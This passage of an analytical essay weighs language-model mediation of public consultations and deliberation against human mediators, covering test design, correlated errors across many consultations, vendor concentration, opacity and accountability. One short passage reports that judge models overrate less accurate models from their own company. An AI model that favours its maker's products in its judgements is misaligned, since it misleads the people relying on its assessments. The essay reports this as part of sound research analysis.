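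They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human one 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for length (the machine wrote about 126 words on average and the mediators 105). A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no significant difference between the machine and the amateur mediators in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, which are the two ratings that matter most to someone worried about being left out.

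Part of the machine's lead may come from choosing among drafts. Each mediator submitted one statement, whereas the machine picked the predicted favourite from many. If two writers are equally good and one can always submit the best of k drafts, that writer beats the other's single draft with probability k ÷ (k + 1), or 67% with two drafts. The machine's predictions are imperfect, so it gains less than this formula suggests, but a 56% win rate is still not enough to conclude that a model writes better individual drafts than an amateur. An organiser may not mind, since producing many drafts quickly and selecting among them is a large part of what the machine offers. The distinction matters more to someone who cites the result as evidence that human mediators are poor at the job.

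The human mediators also had no chance to revise their statements after hearing the group's criticism. Tessler and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that participants preferred the machine's revised statements to its first ones about two times in three. Human mediators might also have written better statements after hearing the group's objections.

The 56% figure measures the quality of the statements, not how much they vary. Each group had one mediator and one machine, so the experiment can't show how far two people, or two models, would have differed in summarising the same five opinions. The researchers also tried replacing their specially trained model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general model that they simply prompted, and found some evidence that their own performed better. This is a hint that quality depends on the model, but it doesn't show whether the two models' statements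 differed in content.

### Which people to compare with

Tessler and colleagues call their human mediators "nonprofessional". A critic may object that a randomly chosen participant with a few minutes to write is a poor substitute for a trained facilitator. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the organiser would have done instead of using a model.

An organiser deciding whether to use the machine should compare it with the practice it would replace. For a citizens' assembly, that means professional facilitators and members who comment on drafts, so the amateur mediators set too low a standard. For an informal online discussion, the alternative may be that nobody writes a statement. The researchers tested something like this with another 372 participants, who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of members on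 each side of the question, did not change in those groups but rose by about eight percentage points in groups that used the machine. For an informal discussion, this comparison is more useful than one with a professional the organiser would not have hired.

For the council's 4,000 comments, the model should be compared with a team of officials or contractors, including the shortcuts they take. The Department for Transport notes that people analysing a very large consultation sometimes read only a sample. Comments outside the sample then have no chance of reaching the list. A fair comparison should also include any checking of the model's output. The F1 scores measure Consult's labels before anyone corrected them, so they understate the quality of what a council would publish if officials reviewed every label.

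This standard is the right one for choosing between two methods, but a model can meet it and still produce a result that the public has little reason to accept. On one question that online workers coded, the workers' kappa with one another was 0.34, and CAT's kappa with them was 0.37. CAT did better than the workers, but a close ranking based on either one's coding would be unreliable.

People can also choose the comparison group to get the result they want. A supplier can pick coders inconsistent enough to make almost any tool look good, and an opponent can demand that the tool match a team of experts with unlimited time. An organiser should therefore decide who is in the comparison group, and how long they get, before anyone sees a score.

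### A test that would answer the question

The defender's third premise says that results differ at least as much between people as between models. Testing it takes a crossed design, in which every mediator works on every set of material. For theme coding, it might go like this:

1. Researchers take the comments from several real consultations, removing duplicate campaign letters or analysing them separately.
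2. A dozen or more coders, of the kind the council would otherwise employ, each work through the comments alone. They see no labels from a model or from one another.
3. The researchers give the same comments and instructions to every model that the council could realistically buy, and run each model several times.
4. People and models first draft their own lists of themes, and later code the comments again with one shared list.
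5. Before looking at any results, the researchers state how much more the models may vary than the people and still count as equivalent.

The same design can be used for group statements, with writers in place of coders. Each writer summarises the same opinions, and readers judge the statements without knowing who or what wrote them. The design can't be used for facilitators, because nobody can rerun a discussion.

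People need to repeat the task, just as models do, perhaps by recoding some of the comments after a few weeks. Coding with both a shared list and separate lists would show how much disagreement the shared list removes.

The fifth step, the equivalence margin, guards against the common mistake of reporting that people and models vary equally because a small study found no statistically significant difference. Small studies often find none simply because they are small. With a margin, whoever claims equivalence has to demonstrate it. In the flooding example, human coders differed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the council decides that one extra point would not affect any of its decisions, the study has to show that the models' standard deviation is below 4 points, with enough confidence that luck is an unlikely explanation.

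Measuring how much human coders differ takes more coders than most evaluations use. If five coders produce normally distributed figures with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 8.6. With 20 coders, the range is about 2.3 to 4.4. Adding comments doesn't help much, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of coders. Using several consultations helps somewhat, since a coder who is generous on one topic may be strict on another.

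Because a council chooses which model to use, the researchers should also publish each model's results by name, next to the spread of the human coders' results. Readers could then see whether the models fall within the range of ordinary human disagreement or one of them lies well outside it.

None of the studies described so far has done all of this. The government's test of Consult had the most people and comments, but its reviewers were not blinded and it used only one tool. CAT's blind tests had one to three people code each response and used one family of models. Najera and colleagues had only one human annotator, and Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators. Singh's thesis comes closest in overall design, but it used only six invented discussions. None of the three government evaluations sets an equivalence margin.

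A defender can cite CAT's blind tests as evidence that at least one tool agrees with ordinary coders about as well as those coders agree with one another when everyone uses the same list. None of these studies shows that changing the model alters a result less than changing the coder does.

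## Checking whether errors repeat across many deliberations

A model could vary less than people in any single consultation and still do more harm across hundreds of them. If its mistakes are all in the same direction, they add up, while the mistakes of hundreds of separate officials partly cancel out. The size of this effect depends on how strongly errors correlate across deliberations, which has to be estimated for both people and models.

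### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose, as an invented example, that every consultation report states what share of respondents support the government's proposal, and that each figure is off by some number of percentage points. Over a year, these errors average out to an overall tilt in what ministers hear. If all the errors have the same variance, and any two of them have the same correlation, the variance of the average error is:

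σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Here n is the number of deliberations and σ² is the variance of the error in any one of them, so σ is the typical size of an error. ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two deliberations. At ρ = 0, the error in one deliberation doesn't help predict the error in another, and at ρ = 1, every deliberation has the same error. The formula comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n².

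Each error therefore behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, with variance (1−ρ)σ², differs between deliberations, and its effect on the average shrinks as n grows. The other, with variance ρσ², is common to all deliberations, so averaging does not reduce it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that this limit on averaging is a classical result in portfolio theory. Buying shares in more companies reduces an investor's exposure to losses at any one company, but not to a fall in the whole market.

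The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, according to the Incubator for AI, so let n be 600. If people make errors of 5 points each and ρ is 0, their average error over the year is typically √(25/600), or about 0.2 points. If one model makes errors of 2 points each but ρ is 1, its average error is still 2 points. The model is more accurate in every consultation, but its average error over the year is about ten times as large.

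This example assumes that people have no shared lean at all and that the model has nothing else. It also assumes that one model handles all 600 consultations with the same instructions, and that a consultation on school uniforms counts as much as one on disability benefits. The result changes a good deal when ρ does:

| Mediators | Typical error in one consultation | ρ | Typical average error over 600 |
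|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| People | 5 points | 0.1 | 1.6 points |
| People | 5 points | 0.3 | 2.7 points |
| One model | 2 points | 1 | 2.0 points |
| One model | 2 points | 0.5 | 1.4 points |
| One model | 2 points | 0.1 | 0.6 points |

Once ρ reaches about 0.16 for people, they no longer have an advantage over the model, even in the model's worst case. A critic who relies on scale therefore needs evidence that human errors are close to independent, and a defender needs evidence that the model's errors don't repeat.

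### Who bears the errors

The average error over 600 consultations doesn't matter to a resident who answers only one. She is better off with an error of 2 points than an error of 5. Repeated errors matter to people who take part often, or whose way of writing or thinking appears in many consultations.

Suppose a renter writes to ten consultations in a style that one coder in five overlooks. If a different coder handles each one independently, the chance that all ten overlook her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If a single model handles all ten and always overlooks the same fifth of writers, those writers are missing from every report. Both systems lose 20% of comments overall, so average accuracy would not distinguish them.

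Philosophers have developed this worry mainly for hiring, where they argue that repetition can make an otherwise harmless arbitrary decision wrong. An employer who rejects a candidate because of the font on her CV has made a silly decision, but the candidate can apply elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that the employer has wronged her. If every employer uses software with the same quirk, she may be shut out of work altogether. That is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary quirk isn't one.

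A field in which everyone decides with the same algorithm is usually called an algorithmic monoculture. Outcome homogenisation means that, as a result, the same people do well or badly everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) attribute the exclusion argument chiefly to Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. They report that Creel bases it on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. An excluded candidate could reject a monoculture if a cheap, feasible alternative would reduce exclusion, but not if the alternative would only exclude somebody else instead.

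Hedden and Raghavan don't find the argument compelling. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work whichever algorithms the employers use. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first employer hires the top candidate, she leaves the pool, and the runner-up may rank first at the next.

This reply works well for jobs but poorly for consultations. A resident whose concern makes it into the housing report can still take part in the transport consultation, so her success does not improve anyone else's chances there. The same kinds of concern can fill all ten places on every published list. The reply does hold within a single consultation, since a list of ten themes leaves out everything else no matter who compiles it.

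A related argument starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal. That answer is harder to apply to residents, who all have much the same claim to have their comments read properly, even if their views should not prevail. But using a variety of human coders gives residents a fair chance only if the coders' blind spots differ.

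The objection that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that decision-makers who share an algorithm may lose information. They describe a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two employers can each use a private algorithm or a more accurate public one. Each employer does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, but the two may hire better people overall if both keep their private ones, because independent judgements bring in more information. Councils could face the same problem, since each has good reason to buy the most accurate model and little reason to care that the others have bought it too.

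### Errors that recur from one consultation to the next

There is some evidence that models make errors in a consistent direction. In the Incubator for AI's largest test of Consult, reviewers added themes nearly three times as often as they removed them, a net addition of about 0.18 themes per response. This pattern held across the different questions. The team interprets it as reviewers being more inclined than Consult to include themes, so Consult was not necessarily wrong. The pattern might not hold for other subjects, because all the questions came from one consultation on benefits.

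*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six text-coding tasks, with four ways of prompting each. It found that every model softened strong positions towards neutral ones when judging political stances. If models do the same with consultation responses, their reports will repeatedly understate how strongly people feel. The models' other failures varied more, with some avoiding labels for harmful content and others overusing them.

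A forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much of a model's error repeats. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. These biases are the part of the error that repeats, and their squares make up only 3% to 11% of the models' mean squared errors. With ρ in that range, the invented model in the table would leave an average error of 0.4 to 0.7 points over 600 consultations, instead of 2.

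That is only partly reassuring. Much of the scatter in forecasting comes from unpredictable events, which play no part in deciding whether a comment mentions flooding, so the share of error that repeats could be much larger in theme coding. A small shared bias can also do harm if it mostly affects one group, as it would if a model regularly overlooked informal writing.

A government could estimate ρ for its own consultations. It would take finished consultations on perhaps twenty subjects, have people code a few hundred responses from each without seeing the model's labels, resolve the coders' disagreements, and compare the model's figures with theirs. If the model's errors scatter around zero, they mostly cancel out. If nearly all of them fall on one side, their average estimates the part they share. The government could do the same calculation for each team of officials or contractors to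 get a comparable human figure.

### Whether another vendor's model would err differently

The obvious way for a government to guard against a shared error is to buy from several vendors. Most research on correlated errors measures whether two models make the same mistake on the same item. This differs from the ρ in the formula, since two models could make the same mistake about one comment without either repeating it in the next consultation. The research does help show whether a council can avoid an error by changing vendors.

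*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A council that buys one of the most accurate models may therefore find that the others make the same errors.

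Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, and the results favour using several vendors more than the raw agreement rates would suggest. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all of them use one model, they interview the same people, and three quarters of the applicants get no interview. With 20 employers using a variety of models, about 20% got none. Had the rankings been unrelated, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Variety removed most of the exclusion in this simulation, though far from all of it. (Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom nobody should have interviewed.)

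A model's vendor is a poor guide to how much its errors will differ from another model's. Across 15 models in one of Chen's tests, errors correlated at 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model, from Google, and a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did, contrary to its expectation that a checker from another family would share fewer errors with the model it was checking.

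An average correlation also hides the cases in which every model fails. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 maths problems, and all of the models got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice what a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted. Similarly, if every available model misreads a comment in a consultation, the council won't help its writer by switching vendors, even if the average correlation is low.

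*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unknown quantities, their errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. According to the paper, at a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones (1 divided by the bracket in the formula above). Errors overlap less on some other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models that judged the quality of answers.

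The highest of these figures needs the most caution. Spiro found that the three forecasting models' errors correlated at 0.77 and describes the models as a single oracle with noise. The study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1. By this measure, two people who both sensibly say 50% before a coin toss make identical errors, even if they reached their forecasts independently. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events, which would correlate the errors of any two competent forecasters.

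*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more general problem with such measurements. Two students who never speak will still fail the same hard questions. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. The models may share few mistakes beyond those that hard questions cause. Or the models tested may have been too similar, because a blind spot common to all of them would make a question look hard. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

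A resident whose comment goes missing has lost it either way, but the distinction matters for the comparison with people, since a comment that is hard for everyone would probably have confused a human coder too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found evidence that this often happens. The three researchers and 13 models separately classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that had also divided the researchers.

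This doesn't establish that people make the same mistakes as models. Disagreement among coders shows which texts are difficult, but not whether coders tend to misread them in the same direction, and a text that everyone misread in the same way would look easy. The human coders were also doctoral students at one university, so they probably had more in common than officials in different councils would.

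On this evidence, using several vendors should reduce repeated errors, but by less than one would expect from the number of vendors. None of these studies measured whether different models omit the same residents' concerns. The four models that labelled comments on food shops chose very different themes, so their omissions may differ too. But every model tested softened strong political views, so buying from all three vendors would not have removed that error.

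### Contractors, courses and handbooks

The zero in the top row of the table is too favorable to human facilitators, because their errors can also repeat across deliberations. According to DSIT, departments commonly outsource consultation analysis to the private sector, and a firm that handles dozens of consultations is likely to have its own habits. Facilitators also learn from the same courses and guides, such as Involve's. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague set of coding instructions, agreement among people rose. Managers usually want that agreement, but if a widely used handbook tells coders to ignore off-topic remarks, they will all ignore the resident who answers a question about housing by describing her flooded street.

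The concentration of suppliers can be put into the formula. Square each supplier's share of the work and add up the squares to get C, the chance that two consultations picked at random used the same supplier. If errors have a correlation of w within one supplier's work and b between suppliers, the average correlation is approximately:

ρ ≈ wC + b(1−C)

Suppose six contractors share the 600 consultations equally, so that C is 1/6. If each contractor repeats its own error exactly and the contractors' errors are unrelated, ρ is about 0.17. With errors of 5 points, the average error over the year is 2 points, the same as for the single model. If only half of the variance comes from a contractor's habits, the average error falls to about 1.5 points.

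Human habits probably repeat less exactly than this. DSIT reports that there is no standard process for analysing consultations by hand. In a test on 1,200 responses, human labellers made 29 procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, and such slips largely cancel out. The Deliberative Polls that Gastil and his co-authors examined also showed little shared political drift, although they all followed one organisation's method. This is the closest thing to a measurement of a shared human lean across many deliberations, and it suggests that the lean is small.

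Of the studies above, only Spiro gives a figure for ρ among people, citing earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. The break-even point of 0.16 falls inside that range, but those forecasters were answering the same questions, so the figure can't show whether coders' errors repeat across consultations. DSIT doesn't break down the outsourced work by firm, so C for human suppliers is unknown.

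### How many models stand behind the tools

Slightly more is known about the models. In May 2025 DSIT was developing Consult as a free service for all civil service departments, and it ran on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, hosted on Microsoft Azure. If every department used only Consult, C would be 1. The Department for Transport's own tool uses Google's Gemini models, so central government's consultation tools use models from at least two developers.

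If the two tools divided the 600 consultations equally, C would be 0.5. If each model again made errors of 2 points and repeated them exactly, the average error would fall from 2 points to 1.4 with unrelated errors, but only to 1.8 with errors correlated at 0.6. Evidence on shared mistakes is therefore especially important when a government decides whether adding a second vendor is worthwhile.

Counting contracts would not reveal this concentration. In its record, DSIT answered "No" when asked whether an external supplier is involved, because a government team built the tool, even though the tool depends on another company's model. Ten councils could likewise hire ten different firms that all send the comments to the same model. Shared instructions are another source of common error. Consult's theme-finding code, including its prompts, is open source, so a council that reuses it with a different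 model may repeat the same errors.

### One correction, or one update, for everyone

A defender of models can argue that errors are easier to correct when they are concentrated in one model. If a hundred coders each misunderstand comments about drainage in their own way, somebody has to find and correct a hundred misunderstandings, whereas a model's misunderstanding has to be found only once. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since outcomes depend directly on its rankings. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly suggests that distortions in how language models turn learned information into judgements tend to be more stable and easier to modify than people's.

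Correcting past results is cheaper with AI too. In an early test on a sample of responses, DSIT found that Consult took 3 minutes where people took 6 hours, at a four-hundredth of the cost. At 600 consultations a year, a government that finds an error after six months has about 300 affected reports. Running the responses behind them through a corrected model would take little work, whereas rereading them all by hand would take many months, and probably nobody would do it.

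This is a serious advantage, but only if someone looks for the error. Rerunning the tool won't reveal a consistent error, and if every department uses the same tool, no other analysis will happen to reach a different answer. By the time someone finds the error, ministers may also have acted on the 300 reports. A government can rewrite its own prompts in an afternoon, but it can't retrain a hosted model, so if the error comes from the model, it has to wait for the vendor to fix it or switch to another model.

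A vendor's update can reach every process that uses the model on the same day, even if nobody asked for the change. If the new version classifies ambiguous comments as opposition, measured opposition will rise on housing, transport and health at the same time. A change in human habits spreads gradually, because officials retire and contractors lose bids at different times.

### When the vendor has a stake in the question

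Governments also consult the public about AI itself, for instance on copyright in training data or planning permission for data centres. The company whose model sorts the responses may then gain or lose from the result. This is a conflict of interest, but none of the studies above tested whether it distorts the model's summaries.

A slant need not be intentional. Kim and colleagues had models judge whether other models' answers were correct, and the judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. This happens because of shared errors: a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. The result concerns exam questions, not policy, but it shows that a model can favour its maker's products without being instructed to.

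Human contractors also have interests, such as wanting the next contract from the department that commissioned the report. But an organiser can usually find a firm with no stake in the subject, for example by choosing a consultancy that doesn't advise housebuilders to analyse responses on planning. It is much harder to find a model vendor with no stake in a consultation on AI regulation. A rule on training data affects all the leading vendors, even though they compete with one another, so changing vendors may not remove the conflict of interest.

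## Checking what can be inspected, explained and answered for

A resident who suspects that the council's list of themes is slanted needs a way to check it. Critics of AI mediation think this is harder with a model than with an official, because nobody can see why the model put her comment where it did. If they are right, opacity makes model dependence worse than dependence on people. Defenders answer that an official's judgement is just as opaque, and that model dependence only looks worse because researchers can measure it.

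### Why measured dependence looks larger

The defender's argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who wants to know how far a result depends on the model can keep the comments, instructions and settings fixed and change only the model.
2. This is cheap, so researchers do it often and publish the disagreements they find.
3. The same test on a rapporteur means paying a second person to do the whole job. Hardly anyone runs this test.
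4. People therefore hear far more about model dependence than about dependence on rapporteurs, and they would do so even if the two were equally large.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that half of all consultation reports, whether written by people or models, would change in ways that matter if another mediator had written them. If critics rerun 80 of every 200 reports written by models, they will find about 40 that change. If they repeat only 2 of every 200 written by people, they will find about one. Judged by these counts, models would seem 40 times as unreliable as people, even though the two are equally unreliable.

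Research on theme coding has a similar imbalance. In the open-prompt part of their study of the food-shop comments, Najera and colleagues collected 25,200 labels from models but only 40 first-round labels from a person.

So a long list of known model failures is no evidence that people fail less, though they may, since nobody has measured how much they fail. Rerunning the model to find its failures also requires having the comments and still being able to get the model. A resident can't do this if the council keeps the 4,000 comments private, and a council that never tries a second model won't see whether its list depends on the model it used.

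Changing one thing at a time also helps to find causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows, which makes discrimination easier to detect. A council could use this to test Sharoff's suspicion that models neglect informal writing. It would take 200 comments in formal English, have someone rewrite them informally without changing their points, and run both sets through the model. If the count for flooding falls in the informal set, the writing style is the cause. Nobody can run this test on one official, because she would recognise the second set. Researchers can split the two versions among many officials, but they will learn about officials on average, not about the one who coded this consultation.

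An earlier paper by the same team, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), warned that these benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on suitable requirements. The warning is particularly relevant to language models. A council specifies its prompt and its list of themes, but the vendor chose the training data and may keep it secret. An outsider can test how a hosted model responds to different comments without being able to examine the whole process behind its responses.

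### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A judge who explains a sentence says which factors counted and roughly how much weight she gave them. She can't describe what happened in her brain, but people accept her explanation because it is the kind they need when deciding whether to object.

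Zerilli and his co-authors borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explanations in terms of physics, design, and beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough for her friends, even though it doesn't describe her neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors think that people affected by an algorithm should get a similar kind of explanation. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Similarly, a council might tell a resident that her comment would have been counted under flooding if she had not also complained about parking. An official could check this by deleting the sentence about parking and running the comment through the system again.

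They want the standard to rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision, and they would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Other philosophers have replied that design matters more for machines. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. Preventing another crash required knowing about the single sensor, which would be left out of an explanation that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Engineers can also examine and change software in ways that aren't possible with a brain, so they have more responsibility for what the software does.

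This reply applies well to consultations. The convenience store worker's point about spoiled food could disappear because the researchers' method allowed only one theme per comment. Knowing about that limit is more useful to her than any account of how the model weighed her two arguments. A council that uses a hosted model can disclose its prompt, the number of themes it allows and what it does with very long comments, but not how the vendor trained the model, because it doesn't know.

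Another reply is that some algorithms have no reasons that can be put into words. A program that recognises dogs in photographs may rely on a combination of pixels that people have no name for, so any readable explanation is an approximation and may mislead. This is less of a problem for theme coding, where the inputs are words and anyone with access can test what happens when some are removed. It is still a good reason not to rely on the model's own explanation, since a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any label, and fluency is not evidence that the reason is the real one.

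In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but still rejects the double standard argument. Hill argues that the ways the hidden process can go wrong are what matter. Human minds developed slowly and in similar conditions, so people have long experience of one another's failings. But the opacity of AI is "unstable and diverse", because developers build systems quickly, with different data and for different purposes.

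Hill's examples are more dramatic than a list of themes. They include AI that destroys humanity and AI that invents new and better-hidden forms of racism. The argument also rests on no measurements, but instability is what the council's critics complain about. Residents have a much better idea of how a tired official skims than of what next month's version of a model will do. The contrast may be smaller than Hill assumes, since Nakamura and his co-authors found that models disagreed mainly on texts that had also divided people.

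Even a perfect explanation would leave part of the objection unanswered. If the council could show exactly why Mistral's model put the resident's comment under "small businesses", she would still not know why the result should follow that classification when Gemini would have put the comment in a different category. An official's explanation would likewise not show why the result should follow that official's classification rather than another's.

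### How well people know their own reasons

Part of the case against a double standard is evidence that people misreport why they did things. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that they strongly favoured the rightmost pair but did not mention its position when explaining their choice.

Later experiments tricked people into defending choices they had not made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the first, in which people picked the face they found more attractive from two photographs. The experimenter sometimes swapped the photographs before asking for their reasons, and participants reported the swap in only 13% of those cases.

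Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran an experiment closer to deliberation in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. Fifty-six people marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements. Magicians posing as researchers then swapped the questionnaire for one with some answers reversed and asked participants to justify their answers. Participants noticed a problem with 53 (40%) of the 131 reversed answers they discussed, and assumed they had made a mistake. In a much larger online version, people left 55% of the altered answers uncorrected.

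The altered answers didn't fool people completely. Online, people were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they didn't correct them. None of the 56 people in the face-to-face experiment switched candidates afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports evidence from pupil measurements that people can detect a swap without saying so.

In the face-to-face experiment, people also noticed reversals more often when they had felt strongly, with an estimated detection rate of 14% for answers at the midpoint of the scale and 40% for answers at the ends. If rapporteurs are similar, they will explain their firm judgements better than their close calls. Yet a resident is most likely to want an explanation of a close call, such as a decision to merge two suggestions that could easily have stayed separate. But none of these experiments tested a trained rapporteur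 defending her own summary with her notes in front of her, and she would probably do better than passers-by.

Opacity may bother people more in machines than in humans because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this suggestion to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. If they are right, the public's greater unease about a model is weak evidence that the model is harder to understand than a person.

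### Objecting without knowing the cause

A facilitator can separate two suggestions she has merged even if she is wrong about why she merged them. Suppose she merges a citizens' assembly member's point about rural buses into "public transport". The member can object immediately, and the facilitator can give a reason, restore the point or refuse. If she keeps refusing fair requests, the organisers can reassign her or hire someone else next time. None of this requires the facilitator to know her real reasons, so the experiments on misreported reasons do little to weaken her accountability.

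Models can respond to objections too, if the organisers build in a step for them, as the Habermas Machine's designers did. The council in the housing example has no such step, but it wouldn't have one if an official had coded the comments in a back office either. Whether residents can contest a result therefore depends more on the procedure than on the mediator. But when the mediator is a person in the room, members can object even if nobody planned for it.

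Responsibility is harder to replace. Zerilli and his co-authors argue that people need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine doesn't need it because it has no such motives. That may be right about the software, but vendors and councils do have motives. Sanctions are also only one purpose of responsibility. A resident whose concern was left out of the report wants someone who has to look into it, admit the mistake and correct the report.

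An official can answer for a report that a model wrote. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, recommends holding administrative decisions that rely on AI to the standard of explanation that already applies to human ones. The agency remains fully responsible however it reached the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language. This seems the right starting point for consultations too, since the council chose the model and published the list.

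Holding an official answerable works less well when she can't find out what happened. Suppose the number of responses coded as complaints about flooding halves between two consultations because the vendor changed the model. The researchers who noticed such a change in Claude Sonnet 5 were questioning it every day, and an official who runs two consultations a year would have little chance of noticing one. She would have to answer for an error she could neither see nor prevent, and the vendor might not tell her about it. If a colleague had coded the responses, she could at least have asked whether anything had changed.

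### Four checks on three mediators

The argument about opacity mixes up four things a resident might want. Inspecting the process means finding out how the mediator got from the comments to the list. Explaining an output means giving reasons for a particular result, such as a missing theme. Contesting an output means objecting to it and having the objection considered. Answering for it means some person or body has to justify the result and correct mistakes.

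The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. They assume that the council has kept the comments and its instructions.

| Check | Human rapporteur | Hosted model | Stored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the process | Poor: notes and drafts survive, but nobody can rerun her | Fair: people can test it from outside until the vendor changes or withdraws it | Good: the same tests work years later |
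| Explaining an output | Fair: she gives reasons and takes questions, but may be mistaken | Fair: tests show which words mattered, but its own account is unreliable | Fair: as for the hosted model, with more time to test |
| Contesting it | Good, if participants can reach her before publication | Poor, unless the organisers add a step for objections | Poor, unless the organisers add a step for objections |
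| Answering for it | Good: both she and the council can answer | Fair: the council answers, but may be unable to account for the vendor's changes | Fair to good: the council answers and knows which version it used |

The stored model is rated "good" for inspection mainly because it stays the same. If a resident complains after a year, the council can still test the model that coded her comment, whereas a vendor might have retired a hosted model by then. Access to the weights helps less, because they are billions of numbers and the council can't tell from them what data the developer trained the model on.

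Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because one check can't replace another. A resident might rerun a model and prove that it left out her street, but that does little for her if nobody will consider the proof. The last two ratings for models are the easiest to improve, because a named official can hear objections and sign the report.

The common complaint that nobody can see inside a model also applies to a human facilitator. A narrower, better-founded complaint is that the vendor of a hosted model can change the mediator without the council seeing what changed, and then nobody at the council can explain the difference or test the old version.

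### Running the model until the summary suits

Easy reruns help anyone who wants to show that a summary depends on the model used, but they also let an organiser exploit that dependence. She can put the comments through several models and publish the summary she likes best.

Suppose the available models estimate the share of comments about flooding at 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, an organiser who tries five reputable models can, without altering any output, report about 23.5% on average by publishing the highest figure or about 16.5% by publishing the lowest.

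Leaving out a theme can be just as easy. If one run in five leaves flooding out of the top ten, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one list without it.

Organisers can also select among people, by hiring a rapporteur with known sympathies or asking for one more draft. But doing this repeatedly costs more than rerunning a model. At the rates in Involve's sample budget, ten rapporteurs might cost £30,000 to £60,000, and nine of them would know that the council had rejected their reports. A rapporteur can also refuse to rewrite her conclusions, or tell a journalist about the request. Organisers may be able to run a model ten times in less than an hour, without anyone else knowing that they discarded nine of the reports.

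Exact reproducibility does not protect against an organiser who generates ten lists, publishes one and discards the rest. An auditor's rerun will match the published list, because the organiser did produce it that way, but the auditor needs to know about the nine discarded lists.

An organiser can skew the list of themes without being dishonest. An official may think the first list looks odd, then adjust the prompt and rerun it until the themes seem sensible. Some of those adjustments will correct real errors. But if the themes seem sensible because they match what she expected residents to say, the final list will reflect her expectations, even though she may sincerely believe it came from the residents.

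### Whether residents are owed a human listener

Some objections to AI mediation apply even when the model makes no errors. Many deliberative democrats think that citizens owe one another a hearing. On this view, a resident who describes how a flood ruined her shop should be heard by someone her story could move. A model could record every detail correctly without giving her that hearing.

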